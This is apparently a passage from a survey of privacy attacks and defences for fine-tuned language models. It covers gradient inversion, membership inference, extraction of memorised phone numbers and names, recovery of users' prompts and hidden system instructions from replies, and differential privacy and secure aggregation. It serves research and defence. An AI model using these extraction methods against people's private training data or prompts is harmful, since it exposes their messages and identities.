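The best support for LoRA as a privacy measure comes from research on image models. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) attacked vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. With only the LoRA gradients, searches for the original picture ended at different pictures depending on where they started. Some were noisy or had misplaced patches, yet their gradients nearly matched the real gradient. The attacker couldn't tell which picture was right, even with a generator trained on similar images.

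The server could remove much of this ambiguity without poisoning any weights. Badiya and colleagues let the server specify a model that learns position vectors in every layer. The gradients of these vectors show where each patch belongs, and sending them raised PSNR by 10.1 on small pictures and by 7.8 and 11.7 on two sets of larger ones. The extra vectors add little computation, and the paper reports that they also make the model more accurate, so a user would have no obvious reason to object to them.

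Text may be easier to reconstruct than these pictures. An attacker can discard any guess that doesn't consist of real tokens and use a language model to reject most jumbled sentences. But sentences such as "my sister does not know" and "my brother does not know" are equally fluent, so the attacker has to use the gradient to tell them apart, and the gradient of a narrow adapter may not carry enough detail.

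### Deleting entries on purpose

If sparse updates leak less, a device could delete entries from its update to protect the text. The usual method, pruning, keeps the largest entries and sets the others to zero, as FLASC does to save bandwidth. In *Revisiting Gradient Pruning*, Xue, Hu and colleagues explain that pruning is a poor defence against a curious server because the largest entries make up most of the gradient.

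Take a gradient with the entries 10, 4, 2, 1 and 1. Deleting the three smallest removes 60% of the entries but only changes the gradient by

√(2² + 1² + 1²) / √(10² + 4² + 2² + 1² + 1²) = 22%

of its length. Deleting only the 10 changes it by 91%. An attacker who receives the first version has nearly the same target to match as before.

Pruning therefore has to remove almost all of the gradient to protect the data well. Xue and colleagues cite earlier work on images in which pruning gave good protection only after it removed about 99% of the entries, which lowered accuracy by 10%. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern for text. UTR still recovered 60% to 65% after the device deleted 90% of the adapter's gradient, about 25% after it deleted 99%, and under 5% after it deleted 99.9%, but they say that deleting 99.9% also ruins the training.

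Xue and colleagues instead delete both the largest and the smallest gradient entries. In one example, the device removes the largest 5% and the smallest 75% in each layer and sends the remaining 20%. It stores the removed entries and adds them to the next round's gradient, so the model can still learn from them. On images, this protected the data much better than sending the largest 20%, and the model stayed about as accurate. Deleting so many entries also helps against malicious servers, whose attacks depend on exact relationships between entries.

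The proof that dual pruning protects data is based on the distance between the pruned gradient and the true one. This distance is a good measure of protection against an attacker who tries to match the whole pruned gradient. But the deleted entries are zeros, so an attacker can usually see where they are and compare only the others. Li and colleagues recovered text in this way, by matching a small part of the gradient. The entries that the device stores may also reach the server in later rounds, mixed with new ones. Dual pruning would need to be tested on text and against attacks designed for it before anyone could rely on it for private messages.

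### Why a small upload is no guarantee

Sparse sharing protects best when a narrow adapter has to represent a lot of text. Freezing the embedding matrix also helps, because in many models its gradient directly reveals which tokens occur in the text. The adapter attacks described here already assume that the device keeps this matrix frozen.

Even an honest-but-curious server may be able to get past the limit set by the rank, because the query, key and value matrices in a layer all receive the same input Z. If each has its own adapter of rank 8, the gradients of their three A matrices together contain up to 24 combinations of the token vectors, which is enough in principle to recover the 12 tokens of the biopsy sentence.

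The server can also collect combinations over many rounds of training. With the embeddings frozen, a message enters the first attention layer as the same vectors in every round. Suppose a phone keeps training on the same 100 messages, which total 1,200 tokens, using rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices. The server could receive up to 16 new combinations of these vectors per round, or up to 1,200 over 75 rounds. On a model like Llama-2-7B, DAGER's span test might then work again. In practice, successive gradients may be too similar or too noisy for this, but a low rank doesn't rule it out.

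An upload would have to be tiny for its size alone to guarantee that some texts can't be recovered. Any sequence of twenty BERT tokens can be encoded in about 300 bits, which fit in 19 numbers of 16 bits each. Even one bit is enough to reveal whether a message mentions a biopsy.

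## What do a finished adapter and a model's outputs reveal?

Only the server that runs the training receives each device's updates, but the finished adapter may go to anyone. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted over 12,000 LoRA adapters by the end of 2023, some with more than 100,000 downloads a month.

Someone who downloads an adapter gets the combined effect of all the texts it was trained on. Recovering information about those texts is much harder than it is from one phone's update, but the downloader may still be able to learn what the texts were about, whether a particular text was among them, roughly what they said and, in the worst case, their exact words. People who only see a model's replies can learn some of this too, and they may also be able to reconstruct the prompt behind a reply.

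### The subject of the training data

Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 adapters for a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on 18 datasets from five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. A simple classifier then predicted each adapter's domain after training only on adapters from other datasets. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

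The classifier was right 64% of the time when it used the model's replies to 200 neutral requests, such as "Describe your morning routine." Adding token probabilities to the text of the replies did not improve its accuracy. It was right 61% of the time when it used the model's activations and 42% when it used statistics about the adapter's weights. Those statistics recorded only the size of the weight changes, not their direction, so a better analysis of the adapter file would probably reveal more.

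These figures are imprecise because they come from only 18 datasets. The 95% confidence interval for replies runs from 42% to 86%, and the interval for weights goes as low as 19%, which is no better than guessing. Knowing the domain of a hospital's adapter harms nobody, but it matters more when the adapter comes from one person's messages, because the domain could show that the person often writes about an illness.

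An attacker may also be able to estimate how much of the data came from each category. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, do this by comparing a fine-tuned model with the public base model it started from. They don't have the intermediate stages of training, so they use blends of the two sets of weights instead:

θ_α = (1 − α) · θ_base + α · θ_tuned

The researchers blend the model's original and fine-tuned weights in 15 different proportions. At each blend, they take known examples from every category and compute how far a training step on them would move the model towards its fine-tuned weights. Categories that would move it further probably made up more of the fine-tuning data. A small neural network, trained on mixtures the researchers made themselves, converts these measurements into an estimated percentage for each category.

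Huang and colleagues tested the method on models fine-tuned on 5,000 texts from 3 to 10 categories, such as news topics. On average, the estimated share of a category was off by 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2. Assuming equal shares gives an error of 15.4 points, so the error for GPT-2 was only about a third lower. The attacker also needs labelled samples from the same source as the training data, which would be hard to get for private messages.

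### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference starts from a text the attacker already has. Most attacks use the model's loss, or prediction error, on that text:

loss(x) = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a low loss suggests membership. But common phrases have a low loss in any model. Comparing the fine-tuned model with its public base helps to correct for this, as these invented numbers show:

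| Text | Loss in the base model | Loss in the fine-tuned model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| My biopsy is on Friday and my sister does not know | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Thank you for your email | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

An attacker with only the fine-tuned model would guess that the second text was in the training data, because it has the lower loss. Comparing against the base model points to the first text instead, because fine-tuning lowered its loss more. Using a LoRA adapter requires its base model, so the attacker almost always has both models.

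Some earlier research found LoRA resistant to membership inference, but Ran and colleagues point out that it tried only one attack. They ran fifteen, adding the base-model comparison to several that lacked it. The table shows the best results for Llama-2-7B after three training passes through 8,000 or 10,000 texts. The scores are AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random training text above a random outside text, so guessing would score 0.5.

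| Training data | Without the base model | With the base model |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.735 | 0.765 |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.687 | 0.721 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.689 | 0.775 |

More passes made the attacks much stronger, and after ten the best AUC was close to 1. By then the models had become worse at predicting new text, so a developer who cares about quality would normally stop earlier. Two changes to the training also weakened the attacks. Randomly switching off 95% of the adapter's units at each step (dropout) lowered the best AUC by up to 0.154 without making the model much worse. Leaving two kinds of layer without adapters lowered it by 0.121 to 0.145, but the model did somewhat worse on the medical questions.

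An attacker can't judge from an AUC of 0.775 how far to trust a positive result, and Ran and colleagues don't report detection rates at low false-alarm rates. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) report these rates in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, after first examining why average loss works poorly. Fine-tuning a model on 10,000 texts lowered its loss by an average of 0.393 on training texts and 0.331 on similar texts it wasn't trained on. The largest drops came from specialist terms, which fine-tuning had made more likely in both groups. A few such terms can dominate a text's average and hide the small difference that membership makes.

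Their attack therefore counts how often the loss fell and ignores by how much. It slides a window of w tokens along the text and computes

T(w) = (windows where the fine-tuned model has the lower loss) / (n − w + 1)

where n − w + 1 is the total number of windows. The final score is the average of T(w) over several window lengths. One specialist term with a huge drop can affect only the few windows that contain it.

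Across eleven datasets, this raised the average AUC from 0.754, for the best earlier attack, to 0.839. When Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged 1% of texts that were not in the training data, it found 14.6% of the training texts, compared with 5.2% before. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it found about 3% of the training texts in the three datasets of synthetic lessons and stories.

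A positive result at the 1% setting would be right about 94% of the time if half of the attacker's candidate texts were in the training data, but only about 13% of the time if one in 100 were. The attack is therefore most useful to someone who already has good reason to suspect a text was included. The attacker also needs the loss for every token, which anyone with the weights can compute but many commercial services don't provide.

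### Text that resembles the training data

Someone with no specific text to test can search for public text that would have had a similar effect on the model to the fine-tuning data. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for a set of texts whose combined gradients point from the base model's weights towards the fine-tuned ones, using the fine-tuned model to label the texts.

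In one test, Morris and colleagues targeted a version of GPT-2 trained to sort news articles into four topics. They picked 1,000 Wikipedia passages this way and trained a new model on them. The new model sorted news with 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for a model trained on random passages and 88% for one trained on the real data. For film reviews, the figures were 64%, 55% and 81%.

The selected passages did not resemble the real data much more than random ones did. In the news test, they shared 85% of its vocabulary, compared with 82% for random passages. In another test, with a Llama model trained on web pages, the selected texts were much better for training than random ones but almost as far from the real texts in meaning (a distance of 1.329, compared with 1.331). The method finds text that teaches a similar skill, but it can't return a private message that isn't in the public collection.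 The method is a bigger worry for a company that paid for its training data than for the people whose messages are in that data.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a way to learn what the texts said without searching a public collection. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through the base model and the fine-tuned model, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

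δ = h_tuned − h_base

They averaged δ over the texts at each of the first five token positions. The average difference already contained traces of the fine-tuning data. To make these readable, the researchers used the model to translate δ into related words, and they added a magnified δ to the activations while the model answered ordinary requests. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. With δ added, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text about a cake-baking method.

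The researchers gave this information to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. It was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim as a version that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The attack depends on narrow training data. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace, though some models then learned the intended material less well. An adapter trained on one patient's messages about an illness would probably be more vulnerable to the attack than one trained on many people's varied conversations.

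### Recovering the exact words

*Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) uses a definition under which a model has memorised a passage if it exactly reproduces the passage when given the k tokens before it and always choosing the most likely next token. If the attacker types "My biopsy is on Friday and my sister" and the model continues with "does not know", those three words count as memorised.

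A model might also produce "does not know" because the phrase is a natural way to finish the sentence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that reproducing a training text isn't by itself evidence of memorisation, and that researchers should also test similar texts that the model never saw. Phone numbers and email addresses make a clearer test because they are harder to guess.

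Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, put 800 of them into a fine-tuning set of over 80,000 examples, with between 1 and 50 copies of each. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for three passes, then gave each model the text that preceded a number or address and asked for the missing value. The table shows the lowest of the six copy counts they tried at which a model output at least half of the values.

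| Model | Copies in the training data |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 |
| VaultGemma-1B | More than 50, if at all |

The model trained on the value 30 times, because it made three passes over ten copies. The attack also used the same request as the training examples, which made recovery easier. VaultGemma's developers used differential privacy in its original training, but that guarantee doesn't cover text added later, and testing a single model can't show whether differential privacy explains the result. Noor and colleagues found that a high membership score didn't reliably indicate which values an attacker could extract.

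Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, seem to contradict these results. They trained GPT-2 Small for ten passes over scientific papers, with up to 20 copies of each. When they trained all the parameters, the rate of paraphrased copying in the model's output passed 50%. With LoRA, it stayed close to zero. But Wang and Li had the models generate text from an empty prompt, whereas Noor and colleagues supplied the text that came just before the secret. A LoRA model may rarely produce training text unprompted and still complete a record for someone who knows how it begins.

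Real records may leak less than planted ones. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) used a compressed form of LoRA to train Llama-3.2-1B to write follow-up plans from German hospital discharge summaries. Patients' names appeared in the model's input but not in the target answers. When given the 50 tokens before a name, the fine-tuned model and the base model each completed one name correctly.

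When the attacker also supplied the name's first letter, correct completions rose from 25 in the base model to 91 after fine-tuning, but both models produced only 15 different names. The base model had presumably never seen these private records, so it must have been guessing common names, and some of the fine-tuned model's successes may be guesses too. Szep and colleagues also counted how many different names in the output matched any name in the records. That number rose from 3,974 to 4,453, but such a match doesn't connect a name with the right patient.

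Repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the attack produced each name. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when Szep and colleagues made the training steps about ten times larger. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) also found no consistently strong effect of repetition in data with fewer than ten copies of each item. Removing duplicates is still sensible, but it doesn't guarantee the safety of details that appear only once.

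Memorisation also depends on how a developer arranges the training. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that joining several examples into one long sequence sharply reduced memorisation with LoRA. Memorisation was substantial when the examples were kept separate and training made 20 passes over them.

### Working back from a reply to the prompt

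A prompt that never enters any training data can still leak through the model's output. The most revealing output is the full list of probabilities for the next token, which some services and local servers can return. The model computes them from its final vector h:

log p = Wh − c

W is the matrix that scores the vocabulary, and c is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If h has 2,560 entries and the vocabulary has 262,144 tokens, all the probabilities depend on only those 2,560 numbers. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) uses this to compress each step's list of probabilities without losing information. The attack can then combine the lists from many steps of the reply to reconstruct the hidden prompt. This fits Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that the final vector almost always identifies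 the prompt.

Most people see only the reply, which contains much less information. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (AAAI 2026), Ye, Hu and colleagues reconstruct prompts from replies alone. They train an encoder to turn a reply into vectors that the original model can take as input, and the unchanged model then writes the likely prompt. The attacker needs the model's weights, which are public for open-weight models.

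Tests of the attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat used one reply for each user's prompt. For the hidden instructions that developers put before users' words, the tests used replies to eight different questions.

| | Users' prompts | Developers' hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered exactly | 10.4% | 0.4% |
| Similarity score from GPT-4o | 74.5 | 94.2 |

The attack usually recovered the meaning of a prompt but not its wording. Without access to the weights, GPT-4o recovered 4.3% of the users' prompts exactly when given four examples. Ye and colleagues trained their encoder on 15,000 prompts from each dataset they tested it on, so it would probably do worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

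Their example of an attacker is the last machine in a volunteer network, but that machine also receives activations, which usually reveal more of the prompt's wording than the reply does. Reconstructing the prompt from a reply is a greater concern when the attacker has only the reply, for instance because the user posted or forwarded it.

*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) also works without the weights. It has the target model generate text starting from every token in its vocabulary, reverses the order of the tokens, and trains a new model on the result to predict the previous token instead of the next one. After some further training on pairs of prompts and replies, the new model can start from a single reply and write backwards to a possible prompt.

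Many prompts can lead to the same reply, and Suhail and colleagues count any prompt that produces a similar reply as a solution. Suppose a chatbot answers the biopsy message with "You don't have to tell your family before you get the results." An attacker could infer that the user is waiting for medical results and hasn't told a relative. But the attacker couldn't tell from this reply whether the relative is a brother or a sister, or whether the test is a scan on Monday or a biopsy on Friday.

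## How far do differential privacy and secure aggregation limit leakage?

An attacker can learn about private training text from a single phone's update or from the finished model. Differential privacy (DP) adds random noise during training, so the finished model depends very little on any one person's text. Secure aggregation lets a server add up many phones' updates without seeing any of them separately. Secure aggregation adds no noise, so the finished model can still memorise a phone number from the training text. In many systems that use DP, the server collects exact updates and adds the noise afterwards, so DP doesn't hide the updates from the server.

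### Clipping, noise and a running total

The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest effect that one contribution could have, so DP training starts by limiting that effect. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, describe the standard method, DP-SGD. Each round works like this:

1. Clip each contribution. If it is longer than a chosen limit C, shrink it to length C. With C = 1, the update (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
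2. Add up the clipped contributions, then add random noise to every number in the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of zC, where z is the noise multiplier. Divide by the number of contributions and update the model.
3. Add the privacy cost of the round to a running total, and stop training before the total passes the agreed limit.

*DP-LAC*, a 2026 paper on federated fine-tuning, explains that the noise drowns out the useful signal if the clipping threshold C is too large, while clipping distorts the updates if C is too small.

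A convenient unit for the running total is ρ, from a variant of DP called zero-concentrated DP (zCDP). With fresh noise in every round, contributing to one round costs

ρ = 1 / (2z²)

and the costs of several rounds simply add up. The total converts to the usual guarantee through

ε ≤ ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

With z = 7 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε is about 1 for someone who takes part in one round and about 2 for someone who takes part in four.

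How certain an observer can become also depends on how suspicious they were beforehand. If they start with a probability p that a certain person took part, the limit (ignoring δ) is

p · e^ε / (p · e^ε + 1 − p)

If p is 1%, this is about 2.7% for ε = 1 and about 97% for ε = 8.

### One message or one person

If ε covers one message and not everything on a phone, then for k messages from the same person it can grow to kε, and δ can grow to

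δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

In Google's search for words missing from its phone keyboard, Gboard, the privacy guarantee is much weaker for a whole person than for a single word. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports an ε of 0.315 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for each contributed word, such as "dragonborn" or "srry", but each person could contribute up to 60. For all 60 together, the group-privacy formulas give an ε of 18.9 and a δ of about 0.04, which is a very weak guarantee. The true exposure may be much smaller, since the formulas assume the worst case. Sun and colleagues list a guarantee for whole users as future work.

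### Noise on the phone or on the server

In the word search, each phone also randomised its answers before sending them. This is local DP, which gives some protection even against the server, but the guarantee was weak, with an ε of 10 per word. The much stronger guarantee, an ε of 0.315, applies to the combined answers of 15 million users, and only if nobody examines the separate answers.

Local noise is costly because every phone has to add enough to hide its own contribution. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe training with at least 6,500 phones per round and z = 7. If the server adds the noise once, the noise in the average is

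7C / 6,500 ≈ 0.001C

If every phone adds that much to its own update, some of the noise cancels, but what remains in the average is

7C / √6,500 ≈ 0.087C

or about 81 times as much. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, calls local DP for whole users "currently not practical" in training across many devices.

### Adding updates without seeing them

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates without this loss of accuracy. Suppose phones A, B and C hold the numbers 12, 30 and 7, and everyone keeps only the last two digits of each result. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it.

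| Phone | Its number | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | + 58 + 21 | 91 |
| B | 30 | − 58 + 83 | 55 |
| C | 7 | − 21 − 83 | 3 |

The server adds 91, 55 and 3 to get 149 and keeps the last two digits, 49. This is the sum of the original numbers, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. On its own, 91 looks random. In a real system, each phone clips its update, rounds it to whole numbers and masks every entry. Google used secure aggregation for two of its keyboard models, and Xu and colleagues found that it slowed training notably.

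The sum can still reveal text. The summed gradient of three phones is much like the gradient of one phone that holds all their messages, so attacks on batches of text, such as SOMP by Li and Li, also work on it. The attacker wouldn't know which phone a recovered message came from, but the message might identify its sender. Summing gradients from thousands of phones makes recovery much harder because far more text contributes to the sum.

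A malicious server can also arrange for the sum to reveal one person's update. If it secretly controls phones B and C, it knows that they contributed 30 and 7, so it can subtract these from 49 to get A's 12. It could instead send B and C an altered model whose gradient is always zero, so that the sum equals A's update. Phones can guard against this second attack by checking that they all received the same model. Fake phones are harder to detect because they can follow the protocol.

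Noise can help here if the phones each add part of it. In the example with 6,500 phones, each would add noise of 0.087C, and these would combine to the required 7C. The server then never sees an exact sum. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's earlier system combined secure aggregation with distributed noise to limit what the server could observe. But if 6,499 of the phones are fake and add nothing, the real one is protected only by its own 0.087C, which is far too little.

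### Does noise stop reconstruction?

Several papers report that attackers can reconstruct text despite DP. Li and colleagues tested this with their attack on small parts of BERT's gradient, using single sentences from film reviews and a clipping limit of 1. The last row of the table gives the trained model's Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Noise multiplier | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
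|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported ε | 200 million | 575 | 9.4 | 1.87 |
| ROUGE-1, all gradients | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| ROUGE-1, first query matrix only | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Quality of the trained model | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 |

At face value, DP at ε = 1.87 made the model useless and still left about three quarters of the words exposed. Li and colleagues conclude that DP offers limited protection. But they don't say whether the gradients they attacked contained the noise, and the numbers suggest that they didn't. Noise of 0.5 in each of the query matrix's 589,824 entries has a total length of about

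0.5 × √589,824 = 384

while the clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. It would also be strange for the attack on this matrix to do slightly better after the noise had grown fiftyfold. Probably the noise went into training the model but not into the gradients that the researchers attacked.

The noise protects somewhat less than its total length suggests, because an attacker who already has a guess can ignore most of it. The attacker computes the gradient of the guessed text and checks how strongly the noisy gradient points in that direction, where the noise is only 0.5. Suppose the gradients of different texts all have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. An attacker choosing between two possible texts would be right about 92% of the time. With 30,000 wrong candidates, though, about 2,400 would on average score higher than the right one. Noise at this level could therefore defeat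 a search through all possible sentences but still let an attacker confirm a strong suspicion.

The ε of 1.87 doesn't apply to a server that receives individual updates either. DP-SGD's accounting normally assumes that each step uses a random selection of examples and that the selection is hidden from the observer, but the operator of such a server can tell which phone's examples produced each update. Without that assumption, one update with noise of 0.5 has an ε of about 10 at the δ that Li and colleagues used, and every further update adds to it.

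Kalikman and colleagues added noise directly to the gradients they attacked with TIGER, which searches for embeddings that fit the gradient's span. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for 16-token texts on Gemma-3-4B.

| Noise per entry | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER, 1 text | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| TIGER, 8 texts | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| DAGER, 1 text | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

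TIGER describes its reconstructions as the first to succeed in settings defended by DP. But it reports no clipping and no ε, and noise alone gives no guarantee when an update can be any size. If each update were clipped to length 1, a single update would need noise of about 0.6 per entry for an ε of 8 with δ = 10⁻⁵, which is 600 times the strongest noise tested. TIGER therefore shows that a little noise doesn't protect a small batch, which matters because a developer might add a little and call it DP.

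Kalikman and colleagues chose their noise levels to keep the model useful, but in their test Gemma's accuracy hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01. A defender could therefore have used about ten times as much noise as they did. At a noise level of 1, accuracy fell to that of random guessing, so a phone that trains a large model alone probably can't add enough noise for a strong guarantee and still send a useful update.

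Meerza and colleagues also recovered much of the text from gradients with clipping and noise, but they tested no noise level above 0.00001 because BERT's accuracy fell. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a different defence, claims that even a large amount of noise doesn't stop attacks based on the algebra of gradients. That is hard to reconcile with the DAGER scores above, since DAGER is such an attack and the smallest amount of noise defeated it. DAGER's sensitivity to its cutoff might explain part of the disagreement.

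Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that DP-SGD protected images well. Their attack on pictures of handwritten digits produced only meaningless specks when the model was trained at ε = 8. They attacked a small network with an older method, so this is weak evidence about modern attacks on text. They also tested PDP-SGD, a variant that is supposed to provide DP through an extra term in the loss. It improved the models' accuracy but didn't hinder the attack, which they find surprising in a method that they say formally satisfies DP. However, DP requires randomness and the extra term in their formula contains none, so PDP-SGD in this form probably doesn't provide the guarantee.

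### What Google guarantees for its keyboard

Google first offered a formal DP guarantee for a production language model in February 2022, with ρ = 0.81 for Spanish next-word prediction, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). A year later it had more than twenty such models, all of them tiny by current standards, with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters. Xu and colleagues published these values of ε, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, for the models that rank possible words while someone types:

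| Language | Estimated number of phones | Most rounds per phone | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 6.6 million | 3 | 5.13 |
| French | 2.8 million | 4 | 7.31 |
| German, British English, Spanish, Italian | 2.4 to 4.2 million | 5 | 9.01 |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.8 million | 7 | 9.56 |

An observer who starts with 1% confidence could in theory reach 63% for the Russian model and over 99% for the Portuguese one. These guarantees cover everything a phone contributed, but someone who types on two phones gets less protection. The figures also exclude the privacy loss from a modest amount of tuning before the final training run.

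The values are higher than the earlier formula for ρ would give, because Gboard doesn't use fresh noise in every round. DP-SGD's strongest guarantees need the server to pick phones at random, but phones take part only when they are charging and on Wi-Fi. Gboard instead uses DP-FTRL, which doesn't need random selection. It links the noise in successive rounds so that much of it cancels out in the model over a thousand or more rounds. This increases the privacy loss from each contribution, by an amount that depends on how often a phone takes part and how long it waits in between. When Google increased the minimum wait for the Spanish next-word model from one day to six, ρ fell from 0.81 to 0.35.

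In all these models, the server adds the noise, so the published ε doesn't limit what Google could learn from the updates its server receives. The software can process updates without storing them, but users have to trust Google to run it that way. With secure aggregation, as in the US English and Spanish next-word models, the server receives only the exact sum of the updates.

### Training inside trusted hardware

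In Google's newer system, which Daly and colleagues describe, phones encrypt the training text and upload it, whereas traditional federated learning keeps the text on the phone. A program inside a TEE then decrypts the text, trains the model and adds the noise. Before uploading, each phone checks a public log that lists the programs allowed to process its data. A key service, which also runs in TEEs, releases the decryption keys only to those programs. Outsiders can read the programs to confirm that they apply DP, which they couldn't do when an ordinary Google server added the noise.

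The program can also schedule training better because it has all the uploads before it starts. In a comparison on an English model over 5,000 rounds, the new system used each phone's data in at most 3 rounds, spaced at least 1,822 rounds apart. The old system used a phone's data in up to 8 rounds, with a minimum gap of 561. Google then tested a model from the new system on groups of 3.5 million devices. Its ρ was 0.215 (ε of at most 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰), compared with 0.641 (ε of at most 8.3 at the same δ) for the existing model. How fast people typed and how often they corrected the suggestions did not change meaningfully. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

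Crash recovery must not let Google rerun a round and get the same result with fresh noise, because averaging many copies would remove most of the noise. Averaging 100 would leave a tenth of it. The key service therefore records the last result it released and prevents programs from returning to an earlier point.

The main drawback is that the text now leaves the phone. If someone breaks into the TEE, as researchers did with cheap equipment in 2025, they can read the messages directly, without an inversion attack. The keys are meant to expire after a set time, such as 30 days, which limits how long stored uploads are at risk. Daly and colleagues also note that Google can see which encrypted uploads each round uses. Hiding this would give a stronger privacy guarantee with the same noise.

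Google uses a related system for statistics. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes how a language model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) turns unstructured data from people's devices into structured summaries. The system releases only totals, with differential privacy noise added.

### The accuracy cost for larger models

DP has almost no effect on the accuracy of Gboard's small models. When Google replaced its US English next-word model with one trained under DP, accuracy rose by 0.11% and people picked its suggestions 0.39% less often. Larger models are harder to train with DP because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while clipping limits each update's length to C.

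Apple researchers Xu, Song and colleagues (2022) trained a language model with a 100,000-word vocabulary, using DP at ε = 2 to protect each user's data as a whole (*Training Large-Vocabulary Neural Language Models by Private Federated Learning for Resource-Constrained Devices*). On posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, DP raised perplexity from 51 to 66 (lower means better predictions). On requests to a voice assistant, where they started from a model already trained on similar requests, DP made almost no difference (67.2 compared with 67.3).

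Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also found that starting from a good model helped in image tests. They trained only the final layer of two existing models to recognise hot dogs. At ε = 8, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 96.4% for the stronger model and from 88.6% to 84.4% for the weaker one. Training an adapter on a language model also keeps the number of trained parameters low. With a rank-8 adapter on a 2,560 × 2,560 matrix, the norm of the added noise is about 13 times smaller than with the full matrix.

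These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about the trade-offs for models with billions of parameters. The largest model that Daly and colleagues have trained in the new system has 10 million parameters, and they expect much larger ones to need graphics cards inside the TEEs. *DP-LAC* adjusts the clipping limit automatically while fine-tuning a language model across 1,000 simulated clients. It beat earlier automatic methods by 6.6% on average, but that comparison doesn't show how much DP reduces accuracy.

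The number of participants may matter as much as the size of the model. In tests on several Gboard tasks, 500 phones with a noise multiplier of 0.54 and 6,500 phones with a multiplier of 7 produced models of similar quality. The larger group's multiplier was 13 times as high, which gave a far stronger privacy guarantee. A clinic fine-tuning a model on messages from 200 patients couldn't add that much noise without losing accuracy, because the noise in its average update would be over 30 times as large as in the 6,500-phone test.
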